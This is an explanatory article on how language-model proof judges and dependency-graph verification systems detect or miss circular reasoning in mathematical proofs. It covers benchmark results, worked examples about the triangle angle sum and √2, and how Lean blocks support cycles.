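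But many school courses, including the usual one in Chinese junior high schools, accept the fact about shortest paths without proof and derive the triangle inequality from it, as Gemini did. The problem isn't tied to a particular course, so whether the derivation is circular depends on which course one assumes, as with the limit of (sin x)/x.

The other proof is about an infinite arithmetic sequence 1, 1 + d, 1 + 2d, ..., where d is not zero. The problem is to show that it contains an infinite geometric sequence if and only if d is rational, given that 1 comes first when the terms of both sequences are put in increasing order. Gemini began with the "only if" half, where it showed that d must be positive if the geometric sequence exists. It then cited this result in the "if" half to conclude that d is positive. That is circular, because the "if" half is supposed to establish that the geometric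 sequence exists.

The comment printed with the proof correctly makes this objection, but the proof can be repaired in one line. Since 1 is the smallest term, 1 + d is greater than 1, so d is positive whether or not the geometric sequence exists. We can then write d = u/v with u and v positive whole numbers and take the geometric sequence 1, 1 + u, (1 + u)² and so on. Each term exceeds 1 by a multiple of u, and therefore by a multiple of d. So the premise Gemini needed had independent support in the givens, but Gemini cited the wrong source for it.

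Both labels are defensible, but a teacher might well accept the first proof and take only a mark or two off the second. If the other proofs in the category are like these, the judge was strict about circularity. That would fit a more general finding by Guo and colleagues that when Gemini's verdict differed from the human one, Gemini had usually been too strict. For example, it failed a correct proof for using a standard fact that the problem had not listed.

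### How many faulty proofs do judges pass?

Other judges err in the opposite direction. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven LLM judges with human experts on proofs that five models wrote for 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses. The 48 experts, all with at least some doctoral-level training, spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more is a pass. They passed 67.7% of the proofs.

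A judge's "leniency rate" is the share of expert-failed proofs that it passed. It was 38.0% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues consider the best of the seven judges, and 74.8% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Since the experts failed about a third of all proofs, roughly one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed were faulty by the experts' standards, as were just over one in four of those that Llama passed. These figures cover every kind of flaw, so a judge's leniency rate for circular proofs could be higher or lower.

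A judge can also reject a circular proof because of some other mistake, without noticing the circularity. Kong and colleagues measured something close to this with a second test, VerifierBench, a set of 888 proofs written by models. Experts annotated each proof to the end instead of stopping at the first error, and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. Full annotation suits circular proofs better than the ProcessBench format, because the annotator can explain how a late step undermines an early one. The judge had to give a verdict and a reason, and another model compared the reason with the experts' analysis.

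GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% with a correct explanation. It therefore gave a wrong or incomplete reason for about a quarter of its correct rejections. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 37.9% of the invalid proofs, but it explained nearly all of those rejections correctly.

Kong and colleagues also sorted the invalid proofs that two of the judges had accepted by type of error. Reasoning errors made up 74 of the 112 accepted by GPT-5.5 and 152 of the 251 accepted by Intern-S2-Preview-35B. Most of the rest had structural errors, such as unfinished arguments or wrong references to earlier steps. Kong and colleagues conclude that judges struggle with faults that require them to look at the whole argument. That may be true, and it would make circular proofs hard for judges to detect. But the category of reasoning errors also includes slips in arithmetic,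 which a judge can find by checking a single line. Kong and colleagues also don't break down the invalid proofs that the judges rejected, so reasoning errors may be common among the accepted proofs simply because they are common among invalid proofs in general.

### A problem about prime numbers

The appendix to QEDBench prints comments by experts and judges on individual proofs, including a few that the experts called circular or faulted for assuming too much. The most informative case is a problem about the ratio aₙ = pₙ/(n log n), where pₙ is the nth prime. The task is to show that aₙ cannot stay permanently above any number greater than 1 or below any number less than 1.

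Both claims follow immediately from the prime number theorem, which is equivalent to the statement that aₙ tends to 1, but they are much easier to prove. Pafnuty Chebyshev proved a result of this kind around 1850, almost half a century before anyone proved that aₙ has a limit. The expert who graded the solutions thought the problem's wording strongly suggested that solvers should not assume the theorem.

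GPT-5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 openly assumed the prime number theorem. The expert wrote that this "makes the question pointless" and gave them 0.25 and 0.5. OpenAI's o3-deep-research tried to avoid the theorem, but its proof used the fact that pₙ grows like n log n, which is equivalent to it. The expert also gave this proof 0.5 and remarked that it could probably be made to work. The step needed only that log pₙ and log n grow at the same rate, which follows from weaker bounds that Chebyshev proved.

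The table shows how the seven judges graded these three proofs. A dash means the appendix lists no score below 1 for that judge. The appendix is meant to list all such scores, so the judge presumably gave full marks.

| Grader | Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof | o3-deep-research's proof | GPT-5 Pro's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.9 | 0.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | – |
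| Grok 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | 0.75 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 0.9 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | – | – |

If the dashes mean full marks, 15 of the judges' 21 grades in the table were passes, although the expert had failed all three proofs. GPT-5 Pro's proof, which the expert considered the worst, passed every time.

Four judges failed the o3 proof, but only two of them clearly identified the circular reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of a "critical circular reasoning issue". GPT-5.2 Pro didn't use the word "circular", but objected that the growth of pₙ was "essentially the asymptotic behavior the problem is about". Grok 4 marked the proof down for confusing upper and lower limits, and DeepSeek-V3 marked it down for handling limits carelessly.

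The same two judges graded Claude Sonnet 4.5's proof much more leniently. GPT-5.2 Pro passed it, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it "correctly invokes the Prime Number Theorem" and deducted marks for other reasons. Yet both proofs rest on the same premise, that aₙ tends to 1. The judges rejected this premise when it appeared mid-argument without a name, but accepted it when the proof called it the Prime Number Theorem. A judge that checked how the premise was justified would have treated the two proofs alike.

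The judges had an excuse for passing these proofs. When they graded for general correctness, their instructions allowed standard graduate-level theorems, which include the prime number theorem. Under that rule, Sonnet's approach is legitimate, though not very interesting. But the objection to o3's premise then fails too, so the verdicts are inconsistent whether or not such theorems are allowed.

"Circular" may also be the wrong word. The prime number theorem is stronger than the statement to be proved, and mathematicians can prove it without using that statement as a lemma. The objection is that the solvers assumed a result they weren't supposed to use, and no judge could be sure of that from the logic alone.

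### Gaps, circles and wandering proofs

Another expert used stronger language about a solution to an algebra problem, also by o3-deep-research. The model had a map φ between two number systems that preserves sums and products, and needed to show that φ leaves every rational number q unchanged. It wrote φ(q) = qφ(1) = q. The expert commented that this "essentially assumes itself to prove itself", because φ(q) = φ(q · 1) = φ(q)φ(1), and replacing the φ(q) on the right with q requires already knowing that φ(q) = q.

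A kinder reading is that the solver stated a correct step and left out its proof. The equation φ(q) = qφ(1) is true and has an independent proof. Since φ preserves sums, φ(m) = mφ(1) for every whole number m. Adding n copies of φ(m/n) gives φ(m), so φ(m/n) = (m/n)φ(1). GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro also failed to prove that φ leaves the rationals unchanged, and the experts simply noted the missing justification and gave each of them 0.75. The o3 proof got 0.5, though the expert had a second, smaller complaint about it. The experts seem to treat an unproved step as a gap when the solver gives no reason for it, and as circular when the solver hints at a bad reason.

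One combinatorics problem was to prove an identity that counts permutations (orderings of the numbers from 1 to n). An expert gave o3's solution a 0, complaining that it seemed "to go in circles" for several paragraphs and finally "just assumes what is to be proved". Gonzalez and colleagues call this "verbose circularity". The label covers both faults, but only the assumption at the end makes the proof worthless.

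GPT-5.2 Pro graded this solution twice, at 0.5 and 0.25. It found mistakes in the counting argument, but its comments do not mention that the solver assumed the identity. Both times, it gave the solver some credit for stating the identity, which the problem had supplied. One of the rubrics for this problem encourages this, since it lists stating the identity without derivation as an example of work worth 0.25. The final verdict was unaffected because both scores are well below a pass, but training a model on such scores would slightly reward it for copying out the conclusion.

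One graph theory error reported in QEDBench is probably a missing assumption rather than circular reasoning. The main text says that several models "assumed the result" when constructing the dual of a graph drawn in the plane (a second graph with one vertex for each region of the first). In the appendix, however, the experts comment that the construction works only for connected graphs and that the solvers never used this condition. Their comment doesn't suggest that any solver argued from the conclusion.

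QEDBench also overstates how common circular proofs are. It cites Guo and colleagues for the finding that circular reasoning is one of the main weaknesses of leading models, and says humans were involved in the evaluation. But circular reasoning is not among the four main types of error in Guo and colleagues' results, and an LLM, not a human, classified the errors.

### Does it help to tell a judge what to look for?

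A judge would probably find more circular proofs if its instructions mentioned them. Gonzalez and colleagues varied the instructions by giving each problem two rubrics, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and the human experts revised. The "expert" rubric requires general soundness and lets the writer use well-known results. According to the paper, it also penalises circular reasoning. However, neither the general grading scale behind it nor the two sample rubrics in the appendix mention circularity, so it is doubtful whether the judges received a clear warning.

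The "course-specific" rubric penalises writers for using advanced theorems without deriving them. This should help with borrowed lemmas such as the derivative of sine, because a rubric can state what the course has covered.

Changing the rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the experts' under the expert rubric and 0.67 under the course-specific one. Its leniency rate fell from 38.0% to 34.4%, and Llama's from 74.8% to 72.1%. Gonzalez and colleagues call this "rubric insensitivity" and argue that more detailed prompts will not improve judges much.

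The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The human experts graded only with the expert rubric, so a judge that followed the course-specific rubric perfectly would disagree with them whenever a sound proof used a forbidden theorem, which would lower its correlation. The small change in scores is stronger evidence. For example, the average for Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs only fell from 0.957 to 0.926. But we would need to know how many of those proofs used advanced theorems before concluding that the judges ignored their instructions.

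Neither rubric shows the effect of a warning about circularity on its own. Guo and colleagues did warn their judge, by defining circular reasoning in its prompt and giving an example, but they did not run the same judge without that definition, so their study can't show whether the warning helped. A researcher could easily test this by taking proofs that experts agree are circular, adding sound proofs of the same statements, and grading them all with and without one extra instruction. The instruction would tell the grader to check whether the writer could establish each premise without using the conclusion. The sound proofs would show whether the warning just makes the grader raise more false alarms.

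Guo and colleagues tested whether warnings help the models that write the proofs. In one prompt, they told the model to draft a proof, check the logic of each step and redo any step that failed. In another, they told it to avoid vague arguments and to prove any non-trivial theorem from basic facts. A third prompt combined the two. The table shows the percentage of problems that each model then proved.

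| Model | No extra instructions | Check each step | Be rigorous and prove theorems | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.5 thinking pro | 24.5 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| o4-mini | 21.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 37.0 | 36.0 | 32.5 | 37.5 |

The effects are small and go in both directions, and some are probably noise, since each problem was attempted only once. None of the prompts mentions circular reasoning. Checking each step is unlikely to catch it, but the instruction to prove theorems from basic facts is more promising, because a writer who has to prove a lemma rather than cite it may find that its proof depends on the conclusion they are trying to reach.

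### Separate judges and repeated checks

A model that checks a proof it has just written may carry over its assumptions from writing it. Giving the proof to a judge that starts afresh should reduce this problem, and Gemini's two circular proofs are a small piece of evidence that it can. The judge in that study was the same version of Gemini that wrote the proofs, but its prompt described each proof as a student's answer. A model can apparently detect circular reasoning in its own work when the work is presented this way.

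Using a judge from a different company may not add much. Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether judges from four model families favoured proofs from their own family, after adjusting for each proof's quality (as scored by the experts) and each judge's general strictness. Judges scored these proofs between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher than expected, a tiny difference on a scale from 0 to 1. But these are averages, and two models from the same family could both miss a particular kind of circular argument without a visible effect on their overall scores. Neither study compares a fresh judge with one that has seen the solver's rough work, so we can't tell from them how much the separation itself contributes.

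A model that writes good proofs can still be bad at judging them, even when it starts fresh. GPT-5.5 made only 28 reasoning or structural errors in its own 245 proofs, but accepted 99 proofs by other models that contained such errors. Kong and colleagues also compared eleven models on 31 problems that appear in both of their tests. Models that proved more of the theorems tended to reject more of the invalid proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation between theorems proved and a score that also counts mistaken rejections was only 0.21, partly because GPT-5.5 rejected so many valid proofs.

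As a remedy, Kong and colleagues trained a judge on about 2,000 expert annotations and ran it eight times on each proof, accepting the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs held out of training, the eight runs together rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs, compared with 77.0% for a single run, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. The eight runs also beat GPT-5.5, which rejected 80.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 63.2% of the valid ones.

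Running the judge eight times gives only a modest gain because the misses are concentrated on particular proofs, which it misses nearly every time. If each run independently had a 23% chance of missing any given invalid proof, all eight would miss the same proof less than once in 100,000 times, but they all missed 15% of the invalid proofs. Proofs with a true but circular premise are likely candidates, since a judge that checks only whether the premise is true will give the same answer on every run.

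## Does mapping which step depends on which expose the circle?

Running a judge eight times helps little if it checks only whether each premise is true. A more direct method is to record what supports each premise and look for circles. This record is a dependency graph, whose nodes are statements and whose arrows run from premises to the conclusions the writer draws from them. A short program can reliably find circles in such a graph. Producing the graph from ordinary prose is harder, and most systems that do so follow rules that never allow a circle in the graph.

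### The algorithm

The method has five steps:

1. Split the derivation into statements.
2. For each inference, list the premises it uses and draw an arrow from each premise to the conclusion.
3. Merge statements that say the same thing into one node, keeping all their arrows.
4. Search the graph for cycles.
5. Check that every statement with no incoming arrow is a given.

A person or a model has to understand the text to split it into steps, draw arrows showing which step depends on which, and merge steps. The rest is mechanical, provided there is a list of givens.

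Programmers usually look for cycles with a depth-first search. The program starts at the conclusion, moves to one of its premises, then to a premise of that premise, and so on. If it reaches a statement that is already on its current path, it has found a cycle. When a statement has no premises left to explore, the program marks it as finished, returns to the previous statement and tries its next premise. It never explores a finished statement again, so it follows each arrow at most once, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of statements plus the number of arrows.

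### The angles of a triangle

Suppose the task is to prove that the angles of a triangle ABC add up to 180°, and a model writes:

> 1. Extend BC beyond C to a point D.
> 2. Angles ACB and ACD lie along a straight line, so they add up to 180°.
> 3. Together, the angles of the triangle make two right angles.
> 4. So the angles at A and B add up to 180° minus ACB.
> 5. By line 2, ACD is also 180° minus ACB, so it equals the angles at A and B together.
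> 6. Adding ACB to both and using line 2, the three angles of the triangle add up to 180°.

Every line is true, and every inference is valid. But line 3 is the conclusion in Euclid's wording, since two right angles make 180°.

The arrows run from 1 to 2, from 3 to 4, from 2 and 4 to 5, and from 2 and 5 to 6. If we skip the merging step, the search starts at line 6 and goes back to 2 and then 1. It then goes from 6 to 5, 4, and finally 3, which has no premises. It never returns to a statement on its current path, so it reports no cycle. The final check finds that lines 1 and 3 have no incoming arrows. Line 1 is a construction that anyone may make. Line 3 is not a given, so the algorithm reports an unsupported premise. The report is correct, but a reader could easily dismiss it because the premise is true and well known.

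If we merge lines 3 and 6, they become a single node, T. Its premises are lines 2 and 5, and it supports line 4. The search now goes from T to 5 to 4 and back to T, which is still on its path, so it reports a cycle. The final check finds no further problems, because line 1 is now the only statement without an incoming arrow. The same error is now reported as a support cycle instead of an unsupported premise, which is more useful because it shows which lines lead back to the assumption.

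A cycle isn't always a fault, though. Suppose the writer had first proved line 3 properly, by drawing a line through A parallel to BC. Lines 4 to 6 would then be redundant, but the merged graph would still contain the cycle. To tell the two cases apart, a program can mark the givens as established, then repeatedly mark the conclusion of any inference whose premises are all established, until it can mark no more. In the derivation above, it marks lines 1 and 2 and stops, because 4 needs T, 5 needs 4 and T needs 5. With the extra proof, it marks T early and then everything else. For this to work, the graph must record which arrows belong to the same inference, because a statement with two proofs needs only one of them.

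The merging step also needs a limit, because merging every pair of equivalent statements would make a valid solution such as "x + 2 = 5, so x = 3" look circular. *DAG-Math* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) defines a narrower kind of merging. It treats statements as the same if they differ only in wording, spacing, variable names or the order of terms, as x + y and y + x do, but it counts expanding or factoring an expression as a real step. Under this rule, a program should merge lines 3 and 6. It would not merge "sin x equals x plus an error that shrinks faster than x" with the limit of (sin x)/x, because getting from the first to the second requires dividing by x. The check for unsupported statements would have to catch that circle.

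### Proof by contradiction without a false alarm

The usual proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that √2 is a fraction p/q in lowest terms. The final check would wrongly flag this supposition because it is neither given nor already established.

Zhang and colleagues explain how to draw such a proof without a cycle. The conclusion depends on the whole sub-derivation, from the supposition to the contradiction. The arrows therefore run from the supposition to "p is even", then to "q is even", then to the contradiction, and finally to "√2 is irrational", with no arrow running back to the supposition.

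The program also needs to label suppositions and accept one only if a later step closes the branch it opens. Steps outside the branch must not use statements from inside it, because a statement like "p is even" holds only under the supposition. For the same reason, the program shouldn't merge a statement inside the branch with the same statement outside. These restrictions prevent a writer from "supposing" the goal and then using it as if it were proved. The program still rejects the bogus proof "Suppose √2 is rational. But √2 is irrational. Contradiction." because the second sentence has no support and is not a supposition.

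Proofs by induction need the same treatment. The supposition is that the formula holds for one number k, and the branch closes with "if the formula holds for k, it holds for k + 1". A program that merged "the formula holds for k" with "the formula holds for every n" would report a circle in every proof by induction.

### Four systems that use dependency graphs

Several research groups have built systems around such graphs, mostly to find ordinary errors. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, have a language model list the premises of each step. A critic then checks each step's logic using only those premises, on the theory that irrelevant text distracts it. A depth-first search checks for "accumulation errors", which are valid steps that rest on wrong ones, but not for cycles.

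With GPT-4o as the critic, this raised the average accuracy at classifying steps from 68.5% to 79.8% on GSM8K problems and from 66.5% to 76.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Accumulation errors showed the largest improvement. In GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o recognised 13% of these errors when it had the full text and 45% with the new method. However, critics also marked more correct work as wrong. On correct MATH solutions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8%, and that of the small Llama 3.1 8B fell from 90.6% to 51.0%.

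This system could detect begging the question, but only as an unsupported premise. Its error categories include "unsupported assumptions", which would cover line 3 of the triangle proof. However, the instructions for listing premises also create a "step 0", which contains the problem statement and general mathematical principles, and any step may rely on it. The fact that a triangle's angles add up to two right angles looks like a general principle, so a model could easily include line 3 in step 0.

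In *Graph of Verification*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) arrange statements so that premises come before conclusions, have a model check them one by one, and stop at the first error. They tested this on triangles of numbers in which each number is the sum of the two above it. A program supplied the dependency graph. When Qwen2.5-72B judged the whole calculation at once, its F1 was 99.6 for triangles with two starting numbers (one addition) but 49.5 for triangles with eight (28 additions). When it checked each addition separately, its F1 on the larger triangles was 98.1.

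For solutions in ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues gave up on extracting premises, which they consider too fragile. Instead, they treat each paragraph as a node and give the critic all the earlier paragraphs it has accepted. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.7 when it judged whole solutions, 66.5 with the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, and 75.2 with Fang and colleagues' simpler method. The 66.5 figure comes from a public rebuttal by Mukherjee and colleagues, because their code was not yet available. The best result on prose came from using the paragraphs in their original order as the graph, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from checking a solution in small pieces, and less from knowing which piece depends on which.

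Fang and colleagues' method is poorly suited to detecting circles because its critic tests a statement with no premises against the problem or established knowledge, and line 3 is established knowledge. In the prompt for the prose version, the only question is whether the current step is correct, and accepted paragraphs appear under the heading "Correct Preceding Steps". Once the critic accepts line 3, the remaining lines follow from it. The system could catch the error only if the critic, without being told to, rejected a true statement for lacking proof.

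*DAG-Math* instead measures whether a solution uses everything it derives. Zhang and colleagues call a graph "logically closed" if every statement except the final answer supports a later one, and a closed solution with the right answer "perfect reasoning". On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash got the right answer in 52.4% of attempts but produced perfect reasoning in 17.0%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 26.5% and 16.8%. Many of the other correct solutions contained abandoned approaches or facts that no later step used.

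This measure would penalise some detours, but it can't detect begging the question. In the triangle proof, each of the first five lines supports a later one and the conclusion is correct, so the proof would count as perfect reasoning. Zhang and colleagues assume that every step is right, since PRMs or algebra software can check that separately. If a PRM accepted line 3 because it is true, no other part of the method would catch the circularity.

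*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) translates written proofs into the formal language Lean. A language model first draws the dependency graph, and ordinary code checks it for cycles and for "forward references", where a step relies on something that comes later. Another model then turns each statement into a separate lemma, and a third tries to prove the lemma using only the premises the graph lists for it.

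Cabral and colleagues compared this with a version that lets each lemma use everything before it. On 184 undergraduate proofs, enforcing the graph raised the share of steps that Lean accepted from 68.1% to 74.2%. Their overall score, which also measures whether the formal version keeps the original's meaning and structure, rose from 0.417 to 0.545. Part of the gain in overall score is automatic, since the version that enforces the graph gets full marks for structure.

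Of the four systems, only ProofFlow explicitly checks for cycles. It would find none in the triangle proof unless it merged lines 3 and 6, and Cabral and colleagues describe no merging step. Line 3 would become a lemma with no premises. Lean's mathematical library contains the theorem about the angles of a triangle, so the third model could prove line 3 by citing it, and the circular proof would pass.

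If the library lacked the theorem, the model that writes the formal proofs would probably fail to prove line 3. ProofFlow then tries to prove the opposite, and classifies the problem as an error in the written proof only if this succeeds. The opposite of a true statement can't be proved, so ProofFlow would classify the problem as a failure of the model instead. In the best configuration, it classified 5.6% of all steps as failures of the model and 2.2% as errors in the written proof. Cabral and colleagues print six examples of errors in the written proof, which include a false identity and a muddled induction but no circular argument.

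### Rules that keep cycles out of the graph

In their instructions for listing premises, Mukherjee and colleagues say that "A step can NEVER use itself as a premise" and allow premises only from step 0 and earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues likewise tell the model that "no self- or future-dependency is allowed". Under these rules, every arrow runs from an earlier step to a later one, so the graph can't contain a cycle, even if the reasoning in the text is circular.

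The rules are reasonable for most purposes, since they prevent nonsensical output and most writers rely only on earlier lines. But in the earlier example, a writer uses a lemma at step 3 and proves it only at step 12, with the help of step 3. A model that obeys the rules has to leave out the arrow from step 12 to step 3, so the circle shows up only as an unsupported premise.

Fang and colleagues write that the acyclic structure "guarantees well-founded reasoning by removing circular dependencies". This is true of the graph but not of the text, because a person can draw an acyclic graph of a circular argument by leaving out one arrow.

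Merging statements that mean the same thing into one node would make cycles possible again, even under these rules. In the triangle proof, every arrow runs from an earlier line to a later one, and the cycle appears only when lines 3 and 6 are merged. A developer could therefore keep the instructions as they are and merge statements afterwards. The formal definition in *DAG-Math* would allow this, but in the benchmark each numbered step is its own node, so a conclusion repeated in different words gets a new number.

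ProofFlow's graph can contain a cycle only temporarily, because when the check finds one, the system has the language model revise the graph. This is the right response if the model misread the proof. But if the proof is circular, the rejected graph was accurate and the revised one hides the error. It would be safer to show the cycle to a person, or to have a critic judge whether the mistake is in the graph or the proof. Forward references need similar care, because postponing a lemma's proof is normal and is circular only if that proof depends, directly or indirectly, on the step that used the lemma.

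Rules about what a graph should look like can also lead a model to invent dependencies. Zhang and colleagues have the model revise the dependencies until every step supports a later one. When people checked 50 of the resulting graphs, 49 passed. In the one that failed, the model had made the fact that Lauren plays basketball with her friends a premise for the claim that she makes 10 baskets. It may well have added that dependency only so that the first statement would support something.

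*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes CRAFT, a system that has a model solve a problem five times, combines the solutions into one graph, and writes a new solution from it. If the combined graph contains a cycle, CRAFT breaks it by removing the arrow with the least support from the five solutions. Such a cycle often doesn't indicate an error. Given x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, one solution may find x = 6 first and use it to get y = 4, while another finds y first and uses it to get x. Both are sound, but together they produce arrows in both directions between x and y. Deleting one of these arrows is harmless, but the same rule would also erase the evidence of circular reasoning if all five solutions contained the same circular argument.

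### Finding cycles in a ready-made graph

None of this shows whether a language model could find a cycle if it had an accurate graph. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, using 112 short argumentative texts with existing human-drawn graphs of three to ten nodes. They converted the graphs into a structured format, with an identifier for each statement and explicit links between statements, and then made copies with one defect each.

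A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reviewed every graph three times. The table shows how often it caught each defect.

| Defect | Graphs | Caught in at least one run | Caught in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% |
| Link to a statement that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% | 100% |
| Support cycle | 70 | 97% | 97% |

The model did about as well on cycles as on missing fields, although a cycle involves several links and a missing field involves only one entry. Judging by the percentages, it caught 68 of the 70 cycles every time and never caught the other two, so asking again would not have helped.

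It did worse on the 112 original graphs, which are correct. It objected to 11 of them (9.8%), and its verdict on 6.2% of the graphs changed between runs on identical input. These figures exclude complaints about labels that Bąba and Chudziak had filled in mechanically. Many of those complaints were justified. The model objected to 13.8% of the graphs that contained an exception, which is a premise that blocks an argument, and to 5.6% of those without one, because it sometimes read the exception as supporting the argument. Mathematical proofs don't contain such exceptions, so the 5.6% rate may be the better guide for them.

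Bąba and Chudziak also ran an exact program, which found every defect, flagged no correct graphs and never changed its result for a graph. It took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took 2.8 seconds. They acknowledge that the perfect score was guaranteed, because the program checks for exactly those defects. They also discarded one altered graph on which the program's findings didn't match the intended defect. A correct cycle search can't miss a cycle, though, and no number of test cases could establish that for a language model. Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact checks on every graph and using language models only for questions that no program can decide.

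The model's 97% might not hold for longer derivations. Bąba and Chudziak cite earlier research in which language models got worse at finding cycles and other graph reasoning as the graphs grew, and they suspect that their own graphs were too small to show this. Graphs of real solutions are often much larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions to the AIME problems averaged 33 nodes and 49 arrows, and one of its correct solutions to a geometry problem had 121 nodes. The collapse of Qwen2.5-72B's score on the sums also supports this concern, though that task involved no cycles. A developer can avoid the problem by using a program to search for cycles, since it handles a graph of 121 nodes as reliably as one of ten.

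### Recovering the graph from prose

Searching a finished graph is easy, so the main difficulty must be building an accurate one, with the right arrows, merges and list of givens.

The best figures on how well models identify which steps depend on which come from Mukherjee and colleagues. They tested models on solutions of about seven steps, using premises listed by OpenAI's o1-preview as the answer key. People checked 71 of o1-preview's annotations and disagreed with the premises in four. GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in GSM8K solutions and 90% in MATH solutions. Of the premises it listed, 86% matched the key for GSM8K and 69% for MATH. Llama 3.1 70B found 98% and 97% of the premises, with similar precision, but the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B found only about 60%.

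A model that finds 90% of the arrows can still miss many cycles, because a cycle disappears from the graph if even one of its arrows is missing. If the model finds each arrow with 90% probability and its misses are independent, it will recover a complete cycle of three arrows 73% of the time and one of twelve arrows 28% of the time.

An arrow missing from the dependency map can still be detected. Suppose the model fails to record that line 5 of the triangle proof depends on line 4. The map then shows no cycle, but it lists only line 2 as a premise for line 5, and line 5 doesn't follow from line 2. A critic that checks each step strictly against its listed premises should flag this. That is a good reason to combine mapping with step checking, although critics often fill such gaps from their own knowledge.

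Mukherjee and colleagues consider extra arrows mostly harmless, because an unnecessary premise doesn't prevent a critic from verifying a step. That holds as long as arrows run only from earlier steps to later ones. If a system also allowed arrows in the other direction, one wrong arrow could make a sound proof look circular. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked models about each pair of steps separately, the models often listed indirect premises, such as line 3 for line 5. Those extra arrows can't create a new cycle in either kind of system, because they only shortcut existing paths.

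Asking about pairs might therefore suit a search for circles, but the results were mixed. On correct GSM8K solutions, asking about pairs raised the share of premises that GPT-4o found from 93.7% to 99.0%. On solutions into which GPT-4o had introduced an error, it lowered the share from 94.7% to 79.4%. This drop matters because a search for circles has to work on faulty derivations.

The human check of *DAG-Math* graphs, in which 49 of 50 passed, looks more encouraging, but those graphs had already passed several rounds of automatic checking. For 23% of the hardest problems in the benchmark, no acceptable graph was ever produced. Zhang and colleagues observe that models readily cite numerical results but often omit qualitative facts when listing premises. For example, a geometry solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash states that certain points lie in order along a side of a triangle and later adds up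 lengths along that side. The addition depends on the order of the points, but the solution doesn't list it as a premise. A circular derivation may well depend on such a qualitative fact, such as the existence of a limit.

All of these answer keys also follow the rule that premises come from earlier steps, so they never contain the arrow that closes a circle. The scores don't measure how well a model would recover that arrow. To measure this, researchers would need human-drawn graphs of circular derivations and prompts that allow arrows in any direction.

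Merging is still harder to assess because these studies score arrows, not merges. Human graders in earlier sections disagreed about whether a premise restates a conclusion, so we shouldn't expect models to agree on it reliably.

A program can't decide whether an unsupported statement is acceptable if nobody has said what the givens are. A similar problem arose when Bąba and Chudziak had the same Gemini model fill in details of the 112 graphs. Where the format listed the permitted values for a field, the model never used a value outside the list. The field for the type of argument had no such list, and in 27 of the 385 arguments the model entered an unrecognised type. Neither the program nor the reviewing model could have caught these entries, because neither had a standard to compare them with.

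The proof by L'Hôpital's rule that (sin x)/x tends to 1 as x approaches 0 uses the derivative of sin x, and the usual textbook proof of that derivative uses the same limit. The second dependency is not in the written proof, so even a perfect graph of the text contains no cycle. To find the cycle, someone would have to add the textbook proof of each cited lemma to the graph.

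## What do formal proof checkers rule out, and what can still slip in?

Unlike a graph of a written derivation, a proof assistant's library contains the proof of every cited lemma. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extracted the dependency graph of Mathlib, the main mathematical library for Lean, to train a model that suggests useful lemmas. The graph has more than 275,000 nodes, 6.5 million arrows and no cycles. Lean's rules make a support cycle impossible, but they don't stop a writer from openly assuming the conclusion. They also apply only to the formal proof, which may differ from the prose it came from.

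### How Lean blocks a support cycle

Lean processes the commands in a file from top to bottom, so a proof can normally cite only results that come earlier in the file or in an imported file. Here is the circular argument about √2 in Lean-style code. It uses two lemmas that we assume are already proved. `dropOne` is the lemma that if √2 + 1 is irrational, so is √2, and `addOne` is the converse.

```lean
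theorem root : Irrational √2 := dropOne rootPlusOne
theorem rootPlusOne : Irrational (√2 + 1) := addOne root
```

Lean reports an error in `root`, because no result called `rootPlusOne` exists yet. Swapping the lines only moves the error to the other theorem.

A writer can get around the ordering rule by putting both theorems in a "mutual" block, where each proof may cite the other. A proof may also cite its own theorem. Lean then treats the proofs as recursive functions and requires evidence that the recursion terminates. These two theorems take no arguments, so nothing can get smaller from one citation to the next, and Lean rejects them.

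Massot (2025), in *Improved error message for accidentally recursive def*, describes how a new user ran into this rule by accident. The essential line was:

```lean
theorem bar : 0 = 0 := bar
```

A Lean user had already proved a theorem called `bar` and meant to cite it, but Lean treated the line as a theorem citing itself and reported a failure "to show termination". Lean rejected the line even though the statement is trivially true and an independent proof was available, whereas a critic that accepts any true premise would have passed it.

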